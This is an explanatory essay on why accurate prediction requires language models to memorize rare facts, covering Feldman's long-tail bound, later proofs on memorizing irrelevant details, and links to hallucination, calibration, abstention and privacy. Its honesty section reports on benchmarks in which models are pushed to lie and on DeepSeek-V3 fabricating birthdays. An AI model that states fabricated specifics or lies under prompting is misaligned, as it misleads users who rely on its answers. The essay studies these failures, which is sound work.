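# Why accurate prediction requires memorizing rare facts, and what this costs in honesty

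## What it means to memorize a rare fact and to state one honestly

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. To train one, developers collect a large body of text, called the training data or corpus, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until it predicts each word well from the words before it. The model learns patterns that many passages share, such as grammar, and also particular items that occur in only a few. Researchers call storing particular items memorization.

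A training corpus may give some people's birthdays hundreds of times, many others' once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's never. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears all over the web. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

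If mentions of people in such a corpus follow Zipf's law, a common pattern, the i-th most mentioned person appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses a numerical example that fits the birthdays well, with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 draws. Here the items are people and the draws are mentions of their birthdays. The most famous person then gets roughly 4,400 mentions, and about forty people get a hundred or more. About 8,500 people have their birthday mentioned exactly once, and these facts, called singletons, make up about 17% of all mentions. Around 37,000 people, three quarters of the total, are never mentioned.

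These rare items form the long tail, the many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. In the Zipf case, people expected to appear less than once account for about a fifth of all mentions. Collecting more text does not remove the tail, because under such power laws a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once even as datasets grow, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Images have a tail too. Feldman treats pictures of birds as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar examples that share a label, such as one species seen from one angle. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the penguin as a rare exception, since a model that treated penguins like other birds might do worse on both penguins and other birds.

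The usual yardstick for a trained model is its generalization error, which is how often it is wrong on new examples from the same source as its training data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, write it as an average over that whole source D:

err(f) = E over (x, y) from D of L(f(x), y)

Here x is a question, y is its correct answer, f(x) is the model's answer, and L is a penalty, which for birthdays can be 1 for a wrong date and 0 for the right one. Nobody can average over the whole source, so researchers estimate the average on a test set kept separate from the training data.

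Memorizing can lower generalization error because a new example may concern a person who already appeared in the training data. Somebody may well ask about a woman whose birthday the corpus gave once, and a model that stored the date will answer correctly. Usynin and colleagues reject the older practice of equating memorization with overfitting, where performance on unseen data first improves and then deteriorates. Feldman proves the stronger result that on long-tailed data, a learner must memorize rare examples to come close to the lowest error any algorithm could reach.

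Some rare items are not worth storing. A date that appears only once may be a misprint, and a learner has little evidence to tell whether it is. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize much research for grouping valid but unusual examples with noise, although memorizing the two has very different effects (*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*).

### Three meanings of memorization

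Label memorization concerns a model's dependence on a single training example. Feldman defines it by leaving that example out:

mem = Pr[correct when trained with the example] − Pr[correct when trained without it]

The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. If a model trained with the obituary gives the right date 95% of the time, and a model trained without it can only guess and is right once in 365 times, the score is about 0.95. Einstein's birthday is the one the model gives most reliably, but by this definition it is hardly memorized, with a score close to zero, because deleting one of hundreds of mentions barely changes the model's answers.

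Computing the score requires training again without the example. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed many alternatives because this takes too much computation for large language models. One alternative, counterfactual memorization, keeps the idea but spreads the computation across many examples. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data, then compare the average accuracy on a text of models trained with and without it.

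The most common definition of memorization in language models is verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a passage of training text word for word. To test for it, researchers commonly split a training passage in two, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the rest. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists a definition that includes rarity, "k-eidetic" memorization, which covers only strings that occur in at most k training examples and that some prompt can make the model produce.

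Reproducing a passage does not prove that a model memorized it. A model told to "repeat after me" will copy text that was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar passages from outside the training data, which the model cannot have memorized. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, they tested ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model reproduced the unseen endings about 24% as often as the seen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorization reflected predictable text.

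The same comparison also detects memorized passages that are too improbable to extract, that is, to recover by querying the model. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ under Llama 3.1 70B could be too high to explain by predictability. Nobody can query a model often enough to see such a passage appear, so extraction recovers only part of what the model has memorized.

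A model can also give the right birthday without being able to recite the obituary that contained it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call this factual memorization and test for it by asking questions about facts that the model has seen only inside documents. They observe that models very often learn facts without memorizing the source documents verbatim, and that the conditions that favor factual memorization may not favor verbatim memorization.

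A third approach measures stored information in bits. Picking one date out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure how much of an item is memorized by how much the model shortens the item's description. They then subtract the part of that reduction that a good general model of the source would also provide. Their example is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply can produce those digits without storing them. They call the remainder unintended memorization. It is also called excess memorization, and it is the information a model holds about its particular training sample beyond what it holds about the source. The total a model can memorize is limited by its capacity, the number of bits its parameters can store.

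The three measures can give different results for a single birthday. If training raises the probability of the right date from 1/365 to 1/10, the date takes 3.3 bits to specify instead of 8.5, so the model has stored about 5.2 bits. Yet a sampled answer is still wrong nine times in ten, the label memorization score is only about 0.1, and the model reproduces no passage verbatim.

The disagreements are larger in experiments. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained the model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three that differed in frequency. They first counted a string as memorized once the model's recall of it passed a fixed threshold. By that measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. They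 then counted a string as memorized once the model predicted it better than a model trained without it, and the order reversed. Frequent strings shared more of the grammar with the rest of the data, so the model trained without them still predicted them well, and the model trained on them took longer to do better.

The exact order depended on the grammar, but the measures also gave different starting points for memorization in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. A result about one kind of memorization therefore need not hold for another. A theorem that a learner must memorize labels doesn't establish how many passages an attacker could recover, and a model can have stored far more than the passages recovered from it.

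### Facts that follow from a rule and facts that do not

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a learner that knows how to compare numbers can judge pairs it has never seen. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, also treats spelling and matching parentheses as systematic, and reports that errors in them disappear as models grow. It illustrates arbitrary facts with pet photographs. Given enough labeled pictures, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs. But if the labels give each pet's birthday, no algorithm will do well on a new picture, because there is no pattern to learn.

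Kalai and colleagues define this formally. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely answers and independently of all other questions, so knowing a million birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. A model can only store such facts one by one, using about 8.5 bits for each birthday, whereas a single learned rule can cover any number of cases.

Models also make mistakes about rule-governed facts, but for a different reason. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poorer model for the task. Step-by-step reasoning helped here, but it cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training data.

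Most real facts fall between these extremes. For example, the year of someone's dissertation narrows down their birth year but not their birthday. "Arbitrary" is therefore an idealization that best fits exact details such as dates, identification numbers and phone numbers.

### Guesses, lies and honest answers

A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model. A fabricated specific is a hallucination in the form of an exact detail, such as a date, name, number or citation. The three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are examples. Some researchers instead define hallucination as output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a model that repeats a misprinted birthday from its training data is not hallucinating, even though the birthday is false. If the training data are all true, as the main proofs assume, a plausible false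 statement is a hallucination under both definitions.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things turn out that way. For example, on days when a weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala remark that a forecaster who announces the annual average every day is calibrated but of little use. Likewise, a model that has no information about a person and assigns equal probability to all 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

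When a model samples a date from an even spread over the year, it prints one definite date, and nothing in the wording shows that the date has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can sensibly predict "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model makes up whole sentences of this type, the vast majority will be false. The conflict between accurate prediction and honesty is sharpest for facts that occur only once in training. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is tied to the share of those facts that occur once.

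A model does not have to give a date, however. It can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". It can also commit to far less, as when Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn".

Honesty here means asserting only what one has grounds for, with confidence to match. A model's grounds are whatever its training or the prompt has supplied, including rules it can apply. At least one AI company, Anthropic, treats these two requirements separately. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi summarizes Anthropic's account of honesty for its Claude models in a list that begins with "truthful" and "calibrated". A model that flatly answers "15 June" without grounds fails the standard even in the one case out of 365 where it is right. Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy, so a model that abstained on every birthday question would still be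 honest enough.

Lying is a narrower fault. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, follows the philosophical definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false and intending the listener to accept it. The test compares a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and its belief with the truth to measure accuracy. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes the same distinction and studies models under instructions that push them toward falsehood, such as a prompt to act as a salesperson and sell a product by any means. A model that has stored the right birthday but gives another because of such a prompt is lying. DeepSeek-V3's answer of "15 June" for Kalai's birthday seems different. If the model had no information about the birthday, the date would have been very likely wrong by its own probabilities, but it would have had no better date to conceal.

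Kalai and Vempala allow a broader use of the word "lie", for any statement that disagrees with the training data, which would include many wrong guesses. The narrower sense is hard to apply because it requires finding out what a model takes to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, can establish this only in some cases, and that in the others honesty is "operationally undefined". Birthdays partly avoid this problem. If a name never occurred in the training data, the model had no grounds for giving a date, and we can know this without examining its internal workings.

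If a model must store rare facts to predict well, whether it succeeds affects both truthfulness and privacy. A model that has stored the facts about a woman whom the corpus mentions once can answer truthfully about her, but a stranger may also be able to get her date of birth, and perhaps her address from the same page, by asking. A model that failed to store her date of birth has still learned from thousands of other sentences that a date follows "was born on", so unless it abstains, it may make one up.

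## The proof that near-optimal prediction requires memorizing rare examples

In the classical theory of machine learning, a learner balances the number of mistakes it makes on its training data against the complexity of its model. A mislabeled picture or an outlier follows no pattern in the rest of the data, so a learner can get it right only by making its model more complex. Under this theory, a learner should leave such examples wrong, and developers keep models simple with techniques called regularization.

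Modern classifiers, by contrast, typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right on most image and text datasets, though often only 50% to 80% of new ones, Feldman notes. Large datasets always contain some wrong labels, so the models must have fitted many of those too. They can even fit labels that have no pattern. In an experiment Feldman cites, Zhang and colleagues randomly gave each picture in ImageNet, a large image collection, one of 1,000 labels. A standard network still learned about 91% of these labels, while its answers on new pictures were no better than chance.

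Feldman argues that the most accurate models fit all their training data, including odd examples, because some of those examples represent rare cases that will come up again, so fitting them lowers the error on new data. Researchers had offered other explanations. One line of work proved that fitting noise can be harmless. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman's follow-up with Chiyuan Zhang, points out that for the problems this work covers, standard algorithms that do not fit everything also reach the lowest error, so harmlessness cannot explain why the most accurate models fit everything. Others suggested that fitting everything makes training faster. Feldman answers that it has little effect on training speed, and that methods with quite different training procedures, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers, tend to fit everything too.

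### The model and the bound

Feldman's basic model has N separate points and no measure of similarity between them. In the birthday example, each point is a person, and the label is that person's birthday. Each point has a frequency, which is the probability that the next example concerns it. The learner receives n labeled examples and then has to label another point drawn according to the same frequencies.

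The learner does not know how frequent any particular point is. At most it knows a prior, which is a list of possible frequencies. Each point gets a frequency drawn at random from this list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The learner may know that a few people are famous and most are obscure, but not which people are famous. A random process independent of the frequencies assigns the labels. Feldman is mainly interested in labels that a learner cannot infer from the labels of other points, such as birthdays.

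For singletons, his main result is:

err ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons misfitted]

Here err is the algorithm's generalization error, averaged over all the randomness in the problem, and opt is the lowest average error that any algorithm could reach. A learner misfits a singleton when its trained model gives that point a different label from the one in the training data. Each misfit costs τ₁ (tau-one):

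τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a random point, which appears exactly once in n examples with probability nα(1−α)^(n−1). The formula averages all possible frequencies, weighting each by this probability (the factor n cancels). So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point, given that it appeared exactly once.

The proof starts by writing the error as a sum over all points, where each point contributes its frequency times the probability that the model mislabels it. Because labels and frequencies are independent, once the training data are fixed, whether the model is wrong about a point carries no information about its frequency. The proof can therefore replace each unknown frequency with its expected value given the data. By Bayes' rule, that value depends only on how many times the point appeared in the data, and it is τ₁ for a point that appeared once.

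The sum then splits into two parts. For points in the training data, an algorithm can reach zero error by repeating every label it has seen. For points that never appeared, the best it can do is predict the most probable label. An algorithm that does both reaches opt, and any misfit adds its full error to opt.

The complete theorem has similar terms for points that appear twice, three times and so on, and it holds for each dataset as well as on average. The best algorithm does not need the prior, since it stores every label regardless.

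### What a rare example is worth

In the Zipf case with 50,000 people and 50,000 mentions, Feldman finds that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. This is lower than 1/n, the person's share of the mentions, because obscure people far outnumber moderately known ones, and many of them got their single mention by luck. For someone with two mentions, the corresponding formula gives about 1.09/n, more than twice as much.

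Failing to fit one singleton adds only about one wrong answer per 100,000 questions. But the roughly 8,500 singletons together account for about 8% of future questions. A learner that stores none of them has to guess on those questions, and how often it guesses wrong depends on how many answers are possible.

| Equally likely answers | Lowest possible error | Added by guessing on singletons |
|---|---|---|
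| 2 | 8.5% | 4 points |
| 10 | 15% | 7 points |
| 365 | 17% | 8 points |

Feldman gives the figures for two and ten answers, and the figures for birthdays come from the same formula. The best possible predictor makes errors only on people who never appeared in training, and about 17% of future questions are about them. In each row, guessing on the singletons raises the error by nearly half.

About two thirds of the benefit of storing singletons comes from about 29% of them, the people who would be mentioned at least 0.5 times on average in a corpus of this size. Most of the rest are so obscure that they will seldom come up again.

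### Why useless examples have to be stored too

The contrast is starker under a simpler prior of Feldman's. Half of all mentions go to n/2 people with frequency 1/n each, and the other half go to n²/2 people with frequency 1/n² each. For n = 50,000, there are 25,000 minor figures with an average of one expected mention each, and 1.25 billion unknowns with 1/50,000 of an expected mention each.

Each minor figure has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so the corpus contains about 9,200 minor figures with a single mention. It also contains about 25,000 unknowns, nearly all mentioned once, because each is very unlikely to appear twice. People mentioned only once therefore account for about 68% of the corpus, and only the minor figures among them, about 27%, are worth storing.

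Suppose each person's label is equally likely to be either of two values. Storing the labels of the 9,200 minor figures lowers the error by about 9 percentage points. Storing the labels of all 25,000 unknowns lowers it by about 0.0005 points, because each has a one in 2.5 billion chance of being the subject of the next question. A learner given the frequencies could skip the unknowns and lose almost no accuracy.

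But the learner has only a list of names with one label each, so it can't tell which singletons are minor figures. To the learner, each has a 27% chance of being one, and so the same expected frequency, about 0.27/n. If it skips half of them, it loses on average half of the 9 points. To be sure of keeping the useful labels, it must keep them all.

The same example shows where the classical advice goes wrong. One standard bound on generalization error adds the error on the training data to a measure of how many labels the model can memorize. Storing one more singleton lowers the training error by at most 1/n and raises the complexity term by about 1/n, so a learner that minimizes the sum gains nothing by storing it. Feldman argues that any such bound that ignores the prior has this defect. To be valid, the bound must also hold when all singletons are unknowns, and storing them is then pointless.

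### When skipping rare examples costs little

Whether memorization is necessary depends on how much of the data falls on points with frequencies near 1/n, not just on the number of singletons. These points are rare enough to appear only once but common enough to come up again. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data that falls on frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. This bound holds for any prior. In the Zipf case that share is about 16%, so the bound is only about 0.03/n, far below the true value of 0.47/n.

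He also proves a converse. Suppose that no point has a frequency near 1/n, so that every point is either clearly common or extremely rare. With n = 50,000, this holds if half of all mentions go to people with more than about 25 expected mentions each, and the other half go to people with fewer than 1/100,000 each. About half of the corpus then consists of singletons, as in a truly long-tailed corpus. Yet a learner that stored none of them would have an error rate at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points, higher than the best algorithm's.

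The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on the shape of the tail. Power laws such as Zipf's have no gap near 1/n, and Feldman cites studies that found long-tailed frequencies in image collections and in the categories of large classification tasks. In their survey, Li and colleagues say the theory assumes, among other things, that low-frequency subpopulations make up a significant part of the data, for example 5% to 10%.

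### Wrong labels and similar examples

The bound so far assumes that every label is correct. Feldman extends it to data with labeling errors by multiplying the penalty for each misfit by a margin, which is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If some other label is more likely, the penalty is zero.

Suppose random dates replace a tenth of the birthdays in the Zipf corpus. For someone with a single mention, the printed date is still right about 90% of the time, and every other date has a probability of less than 0.1%. The margin is about 0.9, so skipping singletons adds nearly as much error as before. The best algorithm therefore stores about 850 wrong dates along with about 7,700 right ones. But a learner doesn't need to store a misprint of Einstein's birthday, and may do worse if it does, because hundreds of other mentions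 give the right date.

The second extension deals with similarity. Real pictures and sentences hardly ever recur exactly, so changing any trained model's answers on only the exact training examples would barely affect its generalization error. Fitting an example can affect that error noticeably only if it also changes the model's answers on related examples.

Feldman therefore replaces points with subpopulations and adds a condition he calls coupling. The model's probability for any set of answers must differ by at most 1 − λ between a training example and a random new example from the same subpopulation. Here λ (lambda) measures how well the training example carries over. The error added by misfitting a singleton becomes λτ₁, so λ = 1 gives the original bound and λ = 0.5 halves the added error.

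A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has λ = 1 if the members of each subpopulation lie closer to one another than to anything else. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the data have very many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. He has no proof for deep networks, but he argues that they share some properties with both methods.

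For a language model, coupling depends on whether training on an obituary helps it answer a differently worded question about the person's birthday. If the model can only reproduce the obituary's sentence, λ is close to zero for such questions, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about them.

### From fitting to memorizing

The bound is about fitting, and a learner can fit an example without memorizing it if the rest of the data already reveal the answer. Feldman's definition of label memorization provides the missing step. For each training example,

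Pr[wrong when trained with it] = Pr[wrong when trained without it] − mem

With ten equally likely answers and no other clues, a model trained without the example is wrong 90% of the time. A model trained with the example needs a memorization score of 0.9 to get it right every time. If the training procedure caps the score at 0.5, the model is still wrong on at least 40% of its singletons.

Feldman calculates how much such a cap raises error for ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. With 50,000 examples, the lowest possible error is 1.8%, and the cap adds 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the lowest possible error is 11.3%, and the cap adds 3.5 points. If a single dataset combines a group of the first size with one of the second, the cap raises error more than twice as much for the smaller group. Differential privacy limits memorization in this way, so it reduces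 accuracy on long-tailed data, and better engineering cannot fully remove that loss.

An earlier experiment that seemed to contradict this result gives it indirect support. Arpit and colleagues found that some forms of regularization made networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on their accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not need memorization. Feldman reexamined the accuracy figures and found that nearly all of the regularized networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they had memorized a good deal. Only two techniques kept training accuracy down to about 97%, and with those, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new data. The support is indirect because Arpit and colleagues did not remove rare examples to see what happened, as Feldman and Zhang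 later did with images.

### What carries over to language models

The step from fitting to memorizing assumes that the label cannot be predicted from other data. This assumption holds almost perfectly for birthdays and fails completely for grammar, but many facts are partly predictable. If a model can guess someone's native language correctly 80% of the time from their name and country, storing the fact can raise its accuracy by at most 20 points, so the memorization score cannot exceed 0.2.

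Whether a label is predictable also depends on the learner. Feldman points out that a simple rule may exist but be too hard to find, as when a cryptographic function produces labels that look random to any practical algorithm. A learner that can't find the rule has to memorize labels that a more powerful learner could compute. Better models should therefore need less memorization for facts with a hidden pattern, but just as much for facts without one, such as birthdays.

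*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a general rule cannot replace the arbitrary facts to which it applies. A model that can subtract years still needs a birth year to work out someone's age. But rules do let a model answer more questions from each stored fact. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) describes a case in which one base fact determines a block of answers through known transformations. For instance, a date of birth also determines the person's star sign and their age on any given day. The model then has to store only one fact per block, however many questions the block contains.

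Feldman's bound may understate the value of memorizing a fact, because it includes only the benefit for predictions about that fact's own subpopulation. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study facts that a model can combine. They prove that a linear model that fits its training data can recover certain features it has seen only once, and then predict correctly on combinations of them that never occurred in training, apart from errors due to label noise.

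They also trained networks to add the numbers shown in three images, and included some unusual characters that each appeared exactly once. Networks that processed each image separately could add new combinations containing two of these characters if they had memorized the training data. Strongly regularized networks and networks that processed all three images together did much worse. By analogy, a model that has memorized the birth dates of two people who were each mentioned once could predict which is older, even if no text compared them.

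The case for storing useless facts also depends on the assumption that nothing about a singleton indicates whether it will be useful, which Li and colleagues list among the theory's assumptions. But real text does contain clues. A birthday in a newspaper is more likely to matter again than a tracking number at the bottom of a web page, and a learner that could use this difference would not have to store both. Li and colleagues also describe tests, proposed by Carlini and colleagues, that separate valid rare examples from outliers, for instance by measuring how much the predictions of different models vary. Such clues weaken Feldman's conclusion for obvious junk, but they help much less with two obituaries on the same page, because the text gives little indication of which person anyone will ask about.

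The theorem also measures error relative to the best algorithm, which can still be wrong often. In the birthday example, the best algorithm misses about 17% of questions because no method can infer a date that was never in the data. The result therefore concerns only the additional 8 percentage points of error from not storing singletons, and a developer who accepts an error of 25% does not need to store any.

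Those 8 points also depend on the assumption that people come up in questions as often as they do in the corpus. Rare facts are worth less than the theorem implies if users ask mostly about celebrities, and more if they ask mostly about their neighbors and colleagues. The theorem covers only the memorization of labels, though later work that Feldman cites shows that some tasks require memorizing information about whole examples.

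Abstention makes the largest difference. Feldman's learner must always give a label, and his error measure would count "I don't know" the same as a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for this kind of scoring, because a model that admits uncertainty never scores above an otherwise identical model that guesses. In the birthday example, the best algorithm makes up a date for every person it has never seen. This raises its accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points, but a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know".

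If the deduction for a false answer outweighed the 1-in-365 chance of a lucky guess, the best algorithm would store the same singletons but abstain on unseen people. A model that stored no singletons could abstain on those too. It would answer about 75% of questions correctly instead of about 83%, but it would not have to make up any dates. The theorem thus shows that a model must memorize rare facts to answer questions about them, but leaves open whether it must do so to be honest.

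A model also needs memory to abstain at the right times. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that, on facts without a pattern, a model can be both informative and free of hallucinations only if it can distinguish the facts it has learned from all other plausible statements, which is itself a memorization task. To answer about the 8,500 people with one mention and abstain about the 37,000 with none, a model has to keep some record of which names it has seen. In Feldman's model, the learner can keep that record without storing less of anything else, because its storage is unlimited.

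## Proofs that irrelevant details get memorized too, and that more examples reduce this

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, such as the date that goes with a name. An obituary may also give the woman's street, the time of the funeral and a misspelled surname. A learner that predicts only her birthday needs none of these details. But Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on some tasks, a near-optimal learner must store much of the content of its rare examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

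### What a learner must keep from one example

In the cluster-labeling task, each example is a string of d zeros and ones, and its label is the cluster it comes from. Every cluster has fixed values at a few hidden positions. The other positions are noise, each set by a separate coin flip in every example. Given a new string, the learner has to name its cluster.

Brown and colleagues also simulated this task, using strings of 1,000 bits with about 170 fixed positions per cluster. Two strings from the same cluster agree at all 170 fixed positions and, by chance, at about half of the other 830, for a total of about 585. Two strings from different clusters agree at about 500 positions, give or take 16. A learner that stores one string from each cluster can therefore label a new string by finding the closest stored one, without identifying which agreements matter.

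Keeping only part of each string makes this much less reliable. Suppose there are 300 rival clusters, with one stored string each. Matching on all 1,000 positions gives the wrong cluster less than 1% of the time. The error rate rises to about 20% with 500 positions and nearly 90% with 100, because some rival usually agrees better by chance. A single example doesn't show the learner which positions are fixed. If it knew, it could keep just 20 of them per cluster, since a string from another cluster would match all 20 only about once in a million times.

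The theorem holds for every algorithm and every type of model, so it also rules out compressing the strings in some cleverer way than dropping positions.

### Counting only what is specific to the sample

A good model must contain information about the clusters, so the proof has to separate this from information about the particular training strings. Brown and colleagues use conditional mutual information:

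I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

X is the training data, M is the trained model, and P is a full description of the source, including every cluster's fixed positions and their values. H is entropy, the number of bits that remain unknown. For a training string from a given cluster, an observer who knows P but has not seen the training data knows the 170 fixed bits but not the 830 random ones. If examining the model reduces the unknown part to 100 bits, the model holds 730 bits about that string. The fixed bits do not count because the observer already knew them, so the formula measures only excess memorization. A learner given P could write down the best classifier without using the data, and the formula would then give zero.

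Brown and colleagues prove that

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

for n training strings of d bits each. The symbol Ω (omega) means that the quantity is at least some constant fraction of nd, however large n and d become. In the simplest case, there are as many clusters as training examples, all equally common, and the bound applies to any learner whose error is within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible. About 37% of the examples are then singletons, and the proof concerns these. Its method cannot show that a model must hold more than about 72% of the singletons' bits, though Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure approaches 100%.

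They do prove this stronger result for a second task, which imitates text prediction. Each cluster has a hidden reference string, and each example is a copy of its beginning, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped. The learner must predict the next bit of a new copy. Since the new copy may stop anywhere, any bit of a stored example could be the answer. When a cluster has only one example, the learner also cannot tell which of its bits were flipped. As its error approaches the optimum, the learner must therefore store almost everything about these singletons. An observer who knew the reference strings could then work out from the model where nearly all their flipped bits were.

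When the clusters have Feldman's long-tailed frequencies, the same argument applies even to examples that will almost never matter again, so the learner has to memorize their irrelevant details too.

### How more examples reduce the need

A learner can find a cluster's fixed positions from about log₂ d examples, or ten for strings of d = 1,000 bits, because a random position seldom has the same value in all ten. It can then discard nearly all the noise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how the need for memory falls as examples accumulate. The learner in the paper sees n examples of one cluster and must distinguish new members of the cluster from background examples.

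In the Gaussian task, each example is a list of d numbers. Cluster members are scattered in a bell curve around a hidden center, and background examples are scattered around zero. The center is so close to zero that any one number reveals almost nothing about whether an example is a member, but all d numbers together identify a member fairly reliably. Feldman and colleagues prove that, given n examples, any algorithm that does clearly better than guessing needs excess memorization of order d/n. Ignoring constants, for d = 10,000 that is 10,000 bits with one example, 1,000 with ten and 100 with a hundred.

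A simple algorithm nearly achieves this. Given ten examples, it averages them, keeps the first 1,000 coordinates of the average and discards the other 9,000. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so each coordinate is more reliable and the algorithm needs fewer of them. Up to a logarithmic factor, its memory use matches the lower bound as long as the number of examples n is at most about √d, which is 100 here. Because the lower bound holds for every algorithm, the only way to reduce memorization much further without losing accuracy is to collect more examples.

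For clusters with fixed positions, like those of Brown and colleagues, the required memorization falls much faster, as d/2²ⁿ, so each further example divides it by four. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 positions are fixed. After one example, every position is a candidate, and 1% of the candidates are fixed. A second example eliminates the positions where the two strings differ, about half of them, so about 2% of the remaining candidates are fixed. After a third, about 4% are. Each doubling of this percentage divides the number of positions worth keeping by about four. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 2,500 bits for one example, 625 for two and 156 for three. These figures show only the trend, since the proof requires n to be small compared with log d and subtracts a correction that is large when d is only 10,000.

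Feldman and colleagues also study a task that closely resembles the Gaussian one but uses zeros and ones. The need to memorize again falls as d/n at first, but it drops almost to zero once n exceeds roughly √d · log d, or about 900 for d = 10,000. At that point, a majority vote at each position recovers the cluster's center, and the model can store that instead of details from individual examples. The Gaussian task has no such drop, because its lower bound of order d/n still holds for larger n. It is an open question whether any algorithm comes close to that bound once n is well above √d.

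### Why weak resemblance requires so much memory

The proof uses a strong data processing inequality from information theory. The ordinary inequality is that processing data cannot add information to it. The strong version is that when two things are only weakly related, most of the information about one is useless for learning about the other.

Suppose the Gaussian task has d = 10,000 and a correlation of 1% between corresponding coordinates of two members of the cluster. A model's only information about a new member comes from the cluster's training example. The inequality caps the fraction of this information that carries over at the square of the correlation, which is one bit in 10,000. An error rate of a third or less requires at least a third of a bit about the new member, so the model must hold at least about 3,300 bits about the training example.

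Some of those 3,300 bits could be legitimate knowledge of the cluster's center. A second inequality, relating the center to the training data, limits that part to 1% of the total, so nearly all the bits are excess memorization.

With ten training examples, the proof can use their average in place of the examples themselves, because the average contains all their information about the center. The average is about three times as strongly correlated with a new member as a single example is. The share of the model's information that carries over to the new member scales with the square of this correlation, so it is roughly ten times as large, and the minimum falls to about 330 bits.

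### What follows for unique records

Brown and colleagues point out that to succeed at these tasks, a learner must memorize the details most likely to be sensitive, which are the peculiarities of unique examples from small groups. A model trained on one obituary of a woman has no way to determine which details will help it recognize her in another text. Her home town may come up again and the time of her funeral probably won't, but each appears only once in its training data. As with labels, differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy on such tasks.

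More texts about her would reduce the need to memorize incidental details, but only if the texts are independent. Ten copies of the same obituary contain the same details, so they don't help a learner separate the incidental ones from the lasting facts.

More data can also increase the total amount that must be memorized. Feldman and colleagues extend their bound to mixtures of many clusters, where the requirements of the individual clusters add up. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 Gaussian clusters and d = 10,000, a model trained on one example per cluster must memorize about 100 million bits. Ten examples per cluster reduce this to about 10 million. But if the additional 90,000 examples each come from a new cluster, the requirement rises to a billion. Collecting text from more of the web tends to add both new clusters and more examples of existing ones.

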